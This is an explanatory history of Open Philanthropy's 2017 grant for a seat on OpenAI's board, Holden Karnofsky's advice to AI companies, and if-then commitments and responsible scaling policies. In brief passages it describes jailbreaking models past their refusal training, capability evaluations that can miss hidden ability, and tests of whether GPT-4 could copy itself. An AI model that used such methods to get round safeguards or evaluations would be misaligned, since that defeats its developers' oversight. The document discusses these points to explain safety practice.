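# Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky on influencing AI labs from inside

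## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant for a seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organization in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was its executive director in 2017. Over the following nine years, he tried to make AI companies more careful through a board seat at OpenAI, written advice, conditional safety commitments and, from January 2025, a job at the rival company Anthropic.

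Karnofsky and his colleagues thought that AI might become transformative, meaning that it would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that this could go badly wrong. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on Open Philanthropy's work in the field, Daniel Dewey (2017) distinguished strategic risks, which come from how influential actors respond to advanced AI, from misalignment risks, which come from AI systems that do not reliably do what people want. Alignment research is the technical work of making these systems reliably do what their developers intend.

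In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had started in December 2015 to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Most of its work went into advancing technical AI research, and it later became a leading frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable AI models of its time. A funder worried about such companies can stay outside and pay for independent research, policy work and criticism. It can also work from inside, where it may learn of decisions early and argue about them, though doing so helps the company advance and improves its reputation. Open Philanthropy already funded outside groups, and in March 2017 it also tried to influence OpenAI from inside.

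### The terms

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid as $10 million a year for three years. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board of directors and, jointly with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research where promising work existed, intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might raise, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with outside groups concerned about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

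OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing general support and a partnership. Open Philanthropy said that general support would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, and above all on the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

The page closed by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy counted the informal relationships between the two organizations as an advantage because they would make communication easier. They are also some reason for caution, because Open Philanthropy relied "in large part" on its technical advisers when it picked OpenAI as one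 of the two organizations most worth being close to, and it did not name those advisers. OpenAI staff reviewed the page before publication.

### Why a worried funder would pay

Open Philanthropy first looked for organizations in industry that were openly working toward transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It found two, OpenAI and Google's London laboratory, DeepMind. A third company, Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident that it qualified. Open Philanthropy thought these few organizations would largely determine whether researchers could do good technical work on AI safety and whether their peers would respect that work. It also expected them to help shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed to be approaching.

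Open Philanthropy also thought that work on AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived sooner than most people expected, within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A funder that reasons this way can give heavy weight to futures in which OpenAI matters without believing they are the most likely.

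Open Philanthropy also distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead. A research grant is a bet on one line of work and, often, on one view of how the danger will arise. A close relationship with a leading lab would let the funder respond to many different developments, and meanwhile help it learn about the field and meet top researchers.

The two organizations had already disagreed about one large question, the broad distribution of AI, which OpenAI had stressed at its launch. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a good way to reduce risk, or the opposite if some breakthroughs had to be kept secure against misuse or accidents. By March 2017 it had seen newer statements from OpenAI that fitted its own view and knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected some to appear. It thought that shared values and different starting assumptions were good conditions for a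 productive argument.

The case for the grant depends mainly on two assumptions, that one director could change what OpenAI did and that the money would do little harm by bringing dangerous technology closer. Open Philanthropy did not discuss the risk of acceleration on the page. It wrote that it expected continued AI progress to be good for society on the whole, with some risks.

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people and admitted that its full thinking would be prohibitively difficult to communicate, but it gave some reasons. It was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It usually hesitated to supply too much of any one organization's budget, but OpenAI had enough other income that $10 million a year did not raise that worry.

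Open Philanthropy gave much less to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment for much longer than OpenAI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records an October 2017 grant of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of OpenAI's grant. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research agenda. It increased its support after an outstanding machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of MIRI's research as a whole and aimed to cover about half of its budget. That target limited the grant to about $1.25 million a year, so the difference between the two grants doesn't only reflect how highly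 Open Philanthropy regarded each organization.

Open Philanthropy kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly because it feared that a large sum would signal a stronger endorsement than it meant to give, a concern directly relevant to the OpenAI decision.

It set three questions for judging the OpenAI partnership:

- Had the partnership made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
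- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups, in talent and in its likelihood of making progress toward transformative AI?
- How closely did Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders on the main issues of AI risk?

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal. It has not added answers to the grant page. The answer to the second question is clear, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI developers in the world, and the 2017 forecast was good on that point. For the first question, the public has mainly the recollections of people involved in the grant.

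### Legitimacy and speed

The blogger Ben Hoffman criticized the deal within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only about 3 percent of the money OpenAI expected eventually to have. Hoffman argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, and that the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public backing for it as an AI safety venture. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In the comments, he wrote that he worried less about insiders than about a newcomer a year later, who would see OpenAI on the same list as MIRI and take it for the consensus choice of people who cared about safety.

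Hoffman's readers objected that OpenAI had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted, so it had little need for anyone's endorsement. One suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free because it valued his input, and had charged for it only to have an excuse for refusing others. Hoffman's only evidence about OpenAI's motives was the size of the grant. But his claim about how outsiders would interpret the grant does not depend on those motives, and Open Philanthropy had worried about this kind of signal when it limited its first grant to MIRI.

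Earlier the same month, Hoffman had gone further in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, arguing that if OpenAI's research led toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), a credible competitor to DeepMind would push both labs to hurry and skimp on safety. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence, Hoffman argued, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from groups working on the real problem, and taking up a good part of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety. Several commenters thought it was wrong to describe a two-sided race in 2017, when Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious laboratories. One argued that DeepMind's victories at Go had done far more than OpenAI to stir up competition in Asia. Another made a point close to Open Philanthropy's own, that researchers listen more readily to safety warnings from an organization that also does excellent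 AI research.

This leaves open whether the grant itself sped AI up. Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Good Ventures, gave the fullest reply on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He had reread some of the correspondence from 2016 and debriefed Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, or that its first donors would have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy had slowed things down by taking part. He also denied that OpenAI had sold the seat out of need, recalling that Altman had made a friendly invitation without pressure.

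Most of this is compatible with the case for acceleration, which does not require that OpenAI owed its existence to the grant. A critic on the forum compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1 percent chance each time of a spectacular result. On those made-up numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws, which would give a laboratory with no other money a 26 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰) but add practically nothing for one that could already afford a thousand draws. Moskovitz called the analogy a bad one. He wrote that at Vicarious, where he had sat on the board, new money had come when someone got excited about the story and about smaller milestones, and that OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going.

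The grant's importance depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. Moskovitz pointed to the "up to $1B" that its original funders had promised in theory, but one of Hoffman's readers had remarked in 2017 that promises were not the same as cash. Musk, the most prominent of those funders, donated $38 million in the end, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), a report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Open Philanthropy's $30 million looks much more substantial next to that figure than as 3 percent of $1 billion. OpenAI might still have raised the money elsewhere. Moskovitz is well informed, though he has an obvious stake in the answer, and his account that OpenAI would have turned to investors earlier is plausible. It seems safe to reject the idea that the grant created OpenAI, but harder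 to rule out that it helped a little. If it did speed OpenAI up appreciably, the more likely reason may be the one Hoffman worried about, that safety-minded people went to work there because Open Philanthropy had vouched for it.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things, had set important precedents, and was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company he guessed would have existed in its place. He distinguished the grant from the company, saying that much of the point had been "to be part of their early decision making", and he thought this had brought benefits. The published transcript garbles his overall verdict. In it, he denies ranking this grant with Open Philanthropy's better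 ones and then adds "not one of the worse ones", which suggests that he meant to place it among the better ones.

In his remark about a replacement company, Karnofsky compared the actual world with one without OpenAI, which addresses whether OpenAI has been good for the world. Moskovitz instead considered a world in which OpenAI existed but did not receive the grant, which is the comparison needed to judge the grant. Karnofsky's case on that comparison rested on the board seat, but he did not name a decision that the seat had changed.

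### Karnofsky on the board

Moskovitz said little about Karnofsky's conduct beyond that he was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time and energy on them. Moskovitz was not sure what he could share publicly for legal reasons, and added that it is hard to establish the influence of any one person on a board. Both points are reasonable, but they leave outsiders unable to tell whether Karnofsky changed important decisions or raised concerns to no effect.

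Karnofsky wrote about boards in general in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, where he warned readers that anything that seemed aimed at one organization was really about at least three. He was then on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's own. In April 2017, one of Hoffman's commenters credited Karnofsky's arrival and the safety-minded people already on OpenAI's staff with making OpenAI open in little more than name. Karnofsky can have had only a small part in that, since Open Philanthropy had noticed OpenAI's change of tone before he joined.

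When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed the remaining directors as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman, so Karnofsky held one vote in four. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, John Loeber used OpenAI's tax filings and old versions of its website to count eight directors at the end of 2020, by which time Karnofsky's formal share of the vote had halved.

Karnofsky was a director throughout the most important change to OpenAI's structure in that period. According to OpenAI's chronology, in March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company within the nonprofit, which could take money from investors in exchange for limited returns. An account of what Karnofsky argued for and how he voted would be better evidence of the seat's value than any general description of his role. In his comment, Moskovitz mentions the for-profit arm only as something that would have come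 sooner without the grant.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the fall of 2021, about a year and a half after the three years of funding ended. According to Loeber, he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI issued no press release at the time and took his name off its website between October and November. Open Philanthropy had listed close personal ties to OpenAI's staff among the partnership's advantages, but it lost the seat because of those ties when some of those staff left to build a competitor.

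### Helen Toner and the dismissal of Altman

On September 8, 2021, OpenAI (2021) announced a new director, Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Open Philanthropy employee. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take his place, because she had worked at Open Philanthropy and because Loeber believed the seat was permanent. The second reason is weak. A reader of the timeline objected that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not installed her. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the grant had secured a seat "for a few years", and the grant page includes no right to name a successor.

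Whether Karnofsky helped choose Toner matters because she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. If he did, the 2017 grant played some part in that dismissal. Otherwise, the grant's direct influence ended in 2021.

Altman was soon back in charge, and Toner resigned before the end of the month. Toner (2023) wrote as she left that the board had removed him because of concerns about its ability to supervise the company, not because it wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Six months later, Hetzner (2024) reported that she had accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. If she was right, directors in Karnofsky's old position relied for information on the person they were supposed to oversee, and weekly visits would have been a partial remedy at best.

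OpenAI's first venture investor was harsher, blaming the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. His firm had money at stake, but his anger illustrates a practical limit on such seats. Once investors have come in, directors can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and still lack the support to make the removal last. Loeber put more weight on the number of directors. Three had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced, and he thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed. If he was right, the safety-minded directors could act in November 2023 partly because of vacancies that nobody in 2017 could have planned for.

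In 2017 Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had been both an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He stated that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and asked others to judge the company by behavior that outsiders could verify.

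## Karnofsky's advice to AI companies, 2022–2023

After leaving OpenAI's board, Karnofsky began to say publicly how he thought AI companies should behave. He published most of this advice on his blog, Cold Takes, between December 2022 and February 2023, and expanded on it in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that Open Philanthropy funds. He disclosed throughout that his wife worked at Anthropic.

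### Racing through a minefield

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) asked what a company should do if it may be about to build extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. Rushing could cause a global catastrophe, but if the company holds back, a less careful rival may build the dangerous system instead. He compared this to a race across a minefield in which one mine is big enough to endanger all the runners.

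Karnofsky divided developers into cautious ones, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who don't. He hoped the cautious developers would together always be strong enough to stop the others from deploying dangerous systems, or at least to prevent a catastrophe if they did. They would probably need powerful AI to do this. He expected that if they gave up AI development entirely, the incautious developers would end up with the stronger systems. Critics of AI companies tend to reject this reasoning because it makes fear of AI a reason to build it. One reader of his later advice to companies complained that it left out the obvious option of shutting down their AI research.

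In the Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky imagined an argument inside a leading AI company. One person wants to stop until the company can show that the risk is low. When that fails, she suggests lobbying for regulation, then tighter security, and finally a larger share of the budget for safety research. Her colleague rejects every proposal, saying the company has to stay ahead. The scene is invented, so it isn't evidence about real companies, but much of Karnofsky's later advice was meant to give people in her position a better chance of winning such arguments.

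He listed four things that could help in the Cold Takes post *Jobs that can help with the most important century*:

- Alignment research, which might make safe systems cheap enough that companies would not have to choose between safety and keeping up.
- Strong security, especially for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards.
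- Standards and monitoring. Leading companies would promise not to build or deploy AI that they could not show to be safe, newer companies would feel pressure to do the same, and governments might eventually write similar rules into regulations and treaties.
- Successful, careful AI projects, meaning developers that are among the leaders and still put reducing risk ahead of their lead and their profits.

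### The case for a careful company at the frontier

The fourth item is the most controversial, and the one that gives people worried about AI a reason to help build it. Karnofsky thought a careful company near the front of AI development could design tests for danger and warn the world if its own models failed them. It could buy rivals, or offer them a share of its profits in return for enough control to stop them deploying something dangerous. It could also lobby governments with more credibility than an outside group, and set an example that other companies might follow.

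He expected the largest benefit to come later. In the July interview (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*), he said it matters a lot who has very powerful AI first and what they use it for. AI systems about as capable as human researchers might do the equivalent of thousands of years of alignment research in a few months, so even a short lead could be valuable. A company that used its lead to build still stronger models or a profitable product would lose most of that value.

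The argument therefore assumes that the company will give up money and perhaps its position when necessary, and that the people who help it can tell this in advance. Karnofsky admitted that this is hard to tell. Until AI systems are truly dangerous, he wrote in 2023, a company can always say that it must move fast and raise money now so that it can do good later. A careful company and a reckless one could behave much the same for years. In the interview he said that his case was "not a ringing endorsement" of AI companies, since they could also do great harm by leaving everyone less time to prepare.

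Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that different people wanted DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to lead. If safety-minded people joined all three, they might speed up the whole field without giving the safest company any advantage. Karnofsky replied that all three might be better than the alternatives, and that people's opinions probably had some connection with the truth. If 60 percent of safety-minded people went to one company, 30 percent to another and 10 percent to a third, the result could still be good. This is a fair answer to the worry that their efforts would cancel out, but it does not address the worry about speed, because all three companies would still gain staff. The trade is worthwhile only if the better company's advantage outweighs the time that everyone loses to faster progress, and Karnofsky did not estimate either.

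Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that a valued employee who speaks up could affect the incentives of a company's leaders, but that he generally wouldn't advise taking a job mainly for that purpose. He was more enthusiastic about joining a board, as he had done at OpenAI, and called it one of the best ways to help without working on the problem full-time.

### What he asked companies to do

Karnofsky's main advice to companies is in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023). He wanted them to hire well for their safety teams, give those teams real power, and find ways to work with outside researchers. He thought security needed more effort than commercial incentives would call for, and an early start, because it could take years to get right. He also suggested that companies write their own safety standards, and offered a template for stating which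 observed capabilities would make an AI system dangerous and what measures the company would take if it observed them. He later developed this into what he called if-then commitments.

On governance, he worried that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable product that might cause a global catastrophe. A company could avoid this by becoming a public benefit corporation, which gives its leaders more freedom to serve society, or by putting a nonprofit in control. His example of nonprofit control was OpenAI, but nine months later its board fired Altman and then reinstated him, which showed that legal power alone did not guarantee control.

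Karnofsky anticipated part of this problem. He wrote that he would not want to run a company making costly choices while angry employees and investors asked about the value of their shares. He advised companies to choose employees and investors likely to accept such choices, and to explain early what dangers might arise and what the company might do about them. This is easier for a young company than for one that has already raised billions from investors who expect a return.

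He also wanted companies to decide in advance how they would handle a crisis, including when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would tell if they thought a model was dangerous, and when they would go to the government. He wanted them to decide whether, if they had AI that could do most of what people can do, they would use it for safety research or to build even more powerful AI. He left these decisions to the companies, including when to stop training. In the meantime, they could practice on everyday decisions, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough.

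Companies could announce their answers as public or internal commitments, but he thought these "should generally be non-binding", because nobody could predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones. He still expected a commitment to make a company more likely to make the right choice when that choice conflicted with profit. A company that backs out has to explain itself to its staff and the public. But non-binding commitments let a company drop a sensible rule that has become expensive as easily as a foolish one, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it has done. Karnofsky returned to this problem at Anthropic, where he came to oppose rigid commitments more strongly.

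He said he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions. He chose not to name any, which avoided an argument about favoritism but left readers unable to check his claim.

### The tightrope

Karnofsky also advised AI companies to succeed, because a company that can't raise money, recruit good people and build cutting-edge systems will not be a leader and so will not bring the benefits he hoped for. But he also thought that, by default, the fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers" a lab put out, the better, and AI companies use these to attract money and staff. He called balancing these aims a "tightrope" and gave no rule for how to do it. He wrote less about success because he expected companies to concentrate on it anyway.

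That expectation is a problem for the whole plan. A company is rewarded for success every quarter, while the rewards for caution are uncertain and mostly go to other people. A company that makes many small compromises, each reasonable, can end up far from where it started.

The Cold Takes version of the post included a test for whether a company was really being careful. When a company presented a decision as good for humanity, Karnofsky often asked himself whether the desire for commercial success alone would justify the same decision. Training a chatbot to avoid toxic language, for example, helps to sell it but does not necessarily reduce the risks he was worried about. In another Cold Takes post, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, he wrote that it made him "sweat" when people at AI companies seemed to think that commercial success and benefiting humanity were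 roughly the same goal.

The test can only identify decisions that give little evidence of a good motive. It can't prove a bad one, since a decision can be both profitable and good. Staying at the frontier gives little evidence because a company that wants to lead to reduce risk and one that wants to lead to make money will both try to build the best model. The most important part of a careful company's strategy is therefore almost no evidence that it is careful.

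### Hype and speed

Karnofsky's best guess was that hype and faster progress were bad, though he did not think this was clear-cut. Alignment research, standards and security were all at an early stage, and he feared that too much money would bring in many incautious companies.

Some people thought it was already too late for restraint to help, since AI was getting so much attention in early 2023. Karnofsky replied that the public quickly moves on to other stories and that investment had "tons of room to go up". He was wrong about the attention, which has not faded, but right about the investment. His argument needed the second point, because restraint could only help if there was more investment to come. He did not show that one company's restraint would have kept much of that money out.

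Others thought hype was useful because it told the public what was coming. Karnofsky answered that people grasp much more easily that AI is powerful than why it might be dangerous to the people who build it, so many conclude that their own side should build it first. He wrote on Cold Takes that he had seen this happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples. The mechanism is plausible, but publicity also spread concern about the risks. By July 2023, Wiblin could skip the basic arguments about AI risk because people had heard of it, and mention "a lot of policy attention".

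A third group thought that faster progress might be safer. If transformative AI came later, the world would have more computing power, so people could run many more copies of it at once and the change might be more sudden. Countries they trusted might also have lost their lead by then. Karnofsky's main reply was that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, when few of the precautions would be ready. This is a good reason to give more weight to having time to prepare, though it does not refute the argument about computing power.

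Karnofsky conceded the most to the argument that speeding up AI could be worthwhile if it helped the right company win. He called this "a valid consideration" and said it was why he had written of difficult tradeoffs. The argument is also another form of the case for careful companies. Any company that believes it is the right one can therefore accept his general advice against acceleration and make an exception for itself.

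AI companies, including Anthropic, which Karnofsky's wife helped to found, have not slowed down since. In a 2026 essay, Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of AI's "lightning pace". He said that models that could hardly program four years earlier now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies, and that another year or two of the same trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, what Karnofsky thought possible within ten years will arrive well before then, and the reason Karnofsky gave for wanting more time will have been a good one.

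### Keeping governments at a distance

Karnofsky generally did not want AI companies to urge governments to pay more attention to AI, though he thought that getting to know policymakers could be good. He explained why in *How major governments can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky 2023), published four days after his post for companies. He thought that governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and that they were too inclined to see AI as a contest between countries rather than a danger to everyone. He also thought that even a very influential person would find it harder to predict what a government would end up doing than what a company would. He preferred that governments take modest steps, such as hiring people who understood the risks, funding alignment research and gathering intelligence on AI in other countries.

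One of Karnofsky's readers objected that governments have at least some incentive to protect the public, while companies from the East India Company to modern tobacco firms have ignored the harm they did to others. Karnofsky saw some truth in this but thought premature government involvement had big downsides too.

The disagreement is mostly about timing, because Karnofsky's plan for standards ended with governments enforcing them. A government that acts too early may get stuck with bad rules. But legislation is slow, as Amodei complained in 2026, and a government that waits until experts know what the rules should be may not have them in time. Karnofsky's own estimate of how soon transformative AI might arrive made waiting riskier than he acknowledged in these posts.

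His position had shifted slightly by July. He told Wiblin that he liked the idea of requiring a license for very large training runs, because a government could start with simple conditions and add safety tests once good ones existed. If he could attach one condition at the start, it would be about security. He still advised against setting up new agencies "left and right" and was pessimistic about useful legislation in the short run.

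### From advice to standards

Wiblin did not ask about the February post for companies, because he understood that Karnofsky already considered it superseded. Karnofsky had taken leave from Open Philanthropy in March 2023 and was spending much of his time on standards, the part of the four-part plan where he thought the least was happening. He was advising ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and had examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself without human help.

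Karnofsky hoped that standards would change AI companies' incentives. Drug companies work hard to show that their products are safe because they can't sell them otherwise, and he wanted AI companies to have a similar reason. He had also learned that the details of such standards were hard to work out. Outside auditors usually know less about a model than the company that made it. A rule against building a bigger system after the first signs of danger would have to define "bigger", which is hard because a model can also become more capable through better algorithms, new tools or different instructions. He had come to think that companies might have to start by proposing their own tests and explaining how they would know when to stop.

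Wiblin asked what would happen if a less worried company, such as Meta, refused to take part. Karnofsky suggested an exception that would let a company go ahead with a dangerous system if it could show that someone else was about to build one. This was an early version of an escape clause, which frees a company from its commitment when a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Wiblin objected that the most reckless developer could then set the pace for everyone. Karnofsky asked what the alternative was, since a standard without the exception would hold back only the companies that followed it.

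Karnofsky also accepted that the standards might fail. Even if the leading companies followed them for a few years, nobody else joined, and the leading companies eventually had to give them up, he thought those companies would have had better incentives in the meantime. The value of those incentives would depend on whether the companies used that time to build safeguards that remained after they gave up the standards.

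## If-then commitments, 2023–2024

In 2023 Karnofsky helped ARC Evals, the testing group he was advising, which was later renamed METR, develop the idea of a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A company with an RSP states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop deploying or improving its models until the safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to September 19, 2023, a week before METR publicly explained the general idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanks Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

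METR wanted each company to decide which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it would need, and how its tests would catch early warning signs. Each company also had to be ready to pause if it could not improve its protections quickly, and to let outsiders check that it was keeping its commitments. METR hoped that regulators would later adopt whatever worked, because it expected voluntary commitments alone to be too weak. In October 2023 it edited its page on responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because readers worried that people would treat RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

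### Pausing now or pausing on conditions

While Karnofsky was promoting RSPs, people asked him to say publicly whether he favored a pause in AI development. He answered in an October 2023 post, *We're Not Ready*. He thought there was a more than 10 percent chance of transformative AI within a few years, and that the world could not have adequate protections ready by then. If such AI arrived soon, on something like the current path, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent.

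Karnofsky wrote that if everyone had shared his views, there would have been a global pause backed by regulation, covering AI chips and better algorithms as well as large training runs. The world would then have moved forward in small steps, perhaps for decades, taking each one only once the risk of catastrophe was negligible.

But he did not expect that much agreement, and he was unsure about anything less. A ban only on large training runs would leave companies free to stockpile chips and improve their algorithms, so progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He guessed, with little confidence, that a US law against training runs larger than the biggest so far would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, and that an executive order the next president was likely to cancel would be bad.

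Karnofsky thought a conditional pause could attract people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who found the risks far-fetched could agree to stop if a model ever showed a certain dangerous ability, because they expected to give up little by agreeing. Someone who thought the danger was close could agree because they expected the condition to be met soon. He hoped that once people accepted that a pause might be justified, they could then argue about the conditions, and good regulation would be easier to achieve.

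If-then commitments are a reasonable way to build a coalition, but they only postpone the disagreement. People who accept the same condition for opposite reasons are likely to disagree again when someone has to judge whether a model has met it.

Some of Karnofsky's readers thought he had given up on an immediate pause too easily. One pointed to surveys suggesting that the public would support a strictly enforced global pause. Another doubted that the public would still support a pause that included hardware, since it might effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia. A third, whose views on the danger were very close to his, wondered how far his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI explained his preference for RSPs. He held that interest through his wife and disclosed it at the top of the post. Outsiders can't know the answer, but a conditional pause was certainly much cheaper for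 both companies than an immediate one.

### A worked example

Karnofsky described the general scheme in September 2024 in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank where he was a visiting scholar. A company making an if-then commitment pledges to have safeguards Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky called X a tripwire capability.

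His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. He imagined a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, who had perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model would cross the tripwire if its advice gave this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

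A company with such a model could deploy it only in ways that reliably kept a determined user from getting this help, and would have to store the model weights so securely that terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain them. The first requirement was difficult to meet in 2024, because users could "jailbreak" the best models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get around their training to refuse. A company that could not meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when it saw signs that the tripwire was near.

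The most direct test would be to give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Since nobody can responsibly run that experiment, evaluators use approximations. They can give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future model and advise novices by chat, to find out where expert help matters most. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as asking the model questions about chemistry and biology.

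Answering these questions is much easier than advising on a whole weapons project, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well may still be a poor one. The tests are therefore most informative while models are failing them. Even a failure can mislead if the testers did not try hard enough to get the model's best performance, since better prompts, extra tools or further training might bring out the missing ability. A model may also do well only because it has memorized similar problems.

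A company also needs a safety buffer, because a model can improve a lot between tests. In its first RSP, Anthropic planned to test its models every time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grew fourfold. It tried to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that just missed triggering them could have used four times as much effective compute by the next round, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) short of the danger point while the company completed its evaluation. This calculation depended on an estimate of where the danger begins, made before anyone had seen a model that dangerous.

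Checking the safeguards raises similar problems. Karnofsky suggested using "red teams", preferably including outsiders. They would try to get the forbidden help from the model and approve the protections only if they could not get it. For security, he pointed to guidelines from the research organization RAND on what it takes to protect model weights from different kinds of attackers.

### The first company policies

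Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* lists four levels in the policy's first version. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess, and ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3, which was close to Karnofsky's example, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm. It required strong protection against misuse and against theft of model weights by all but advanced attackers such as states. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind.

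OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which named "critical capability levels" but did not specify which safeguards each one required. DeepMind also had more flexibility if safeguards were late, since it could put a model on hold or add other measures, such as more precise early-warning tests.

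By the time of Karnofsky's paper, sixteen companies had announced that they would publish frameworks of this kind before an international AI summit in France in 2025. That was quick progress for an idea about a year old, though most of the companies had not yet published their frameworks.

### Six tripwires and the case for imperfect policies

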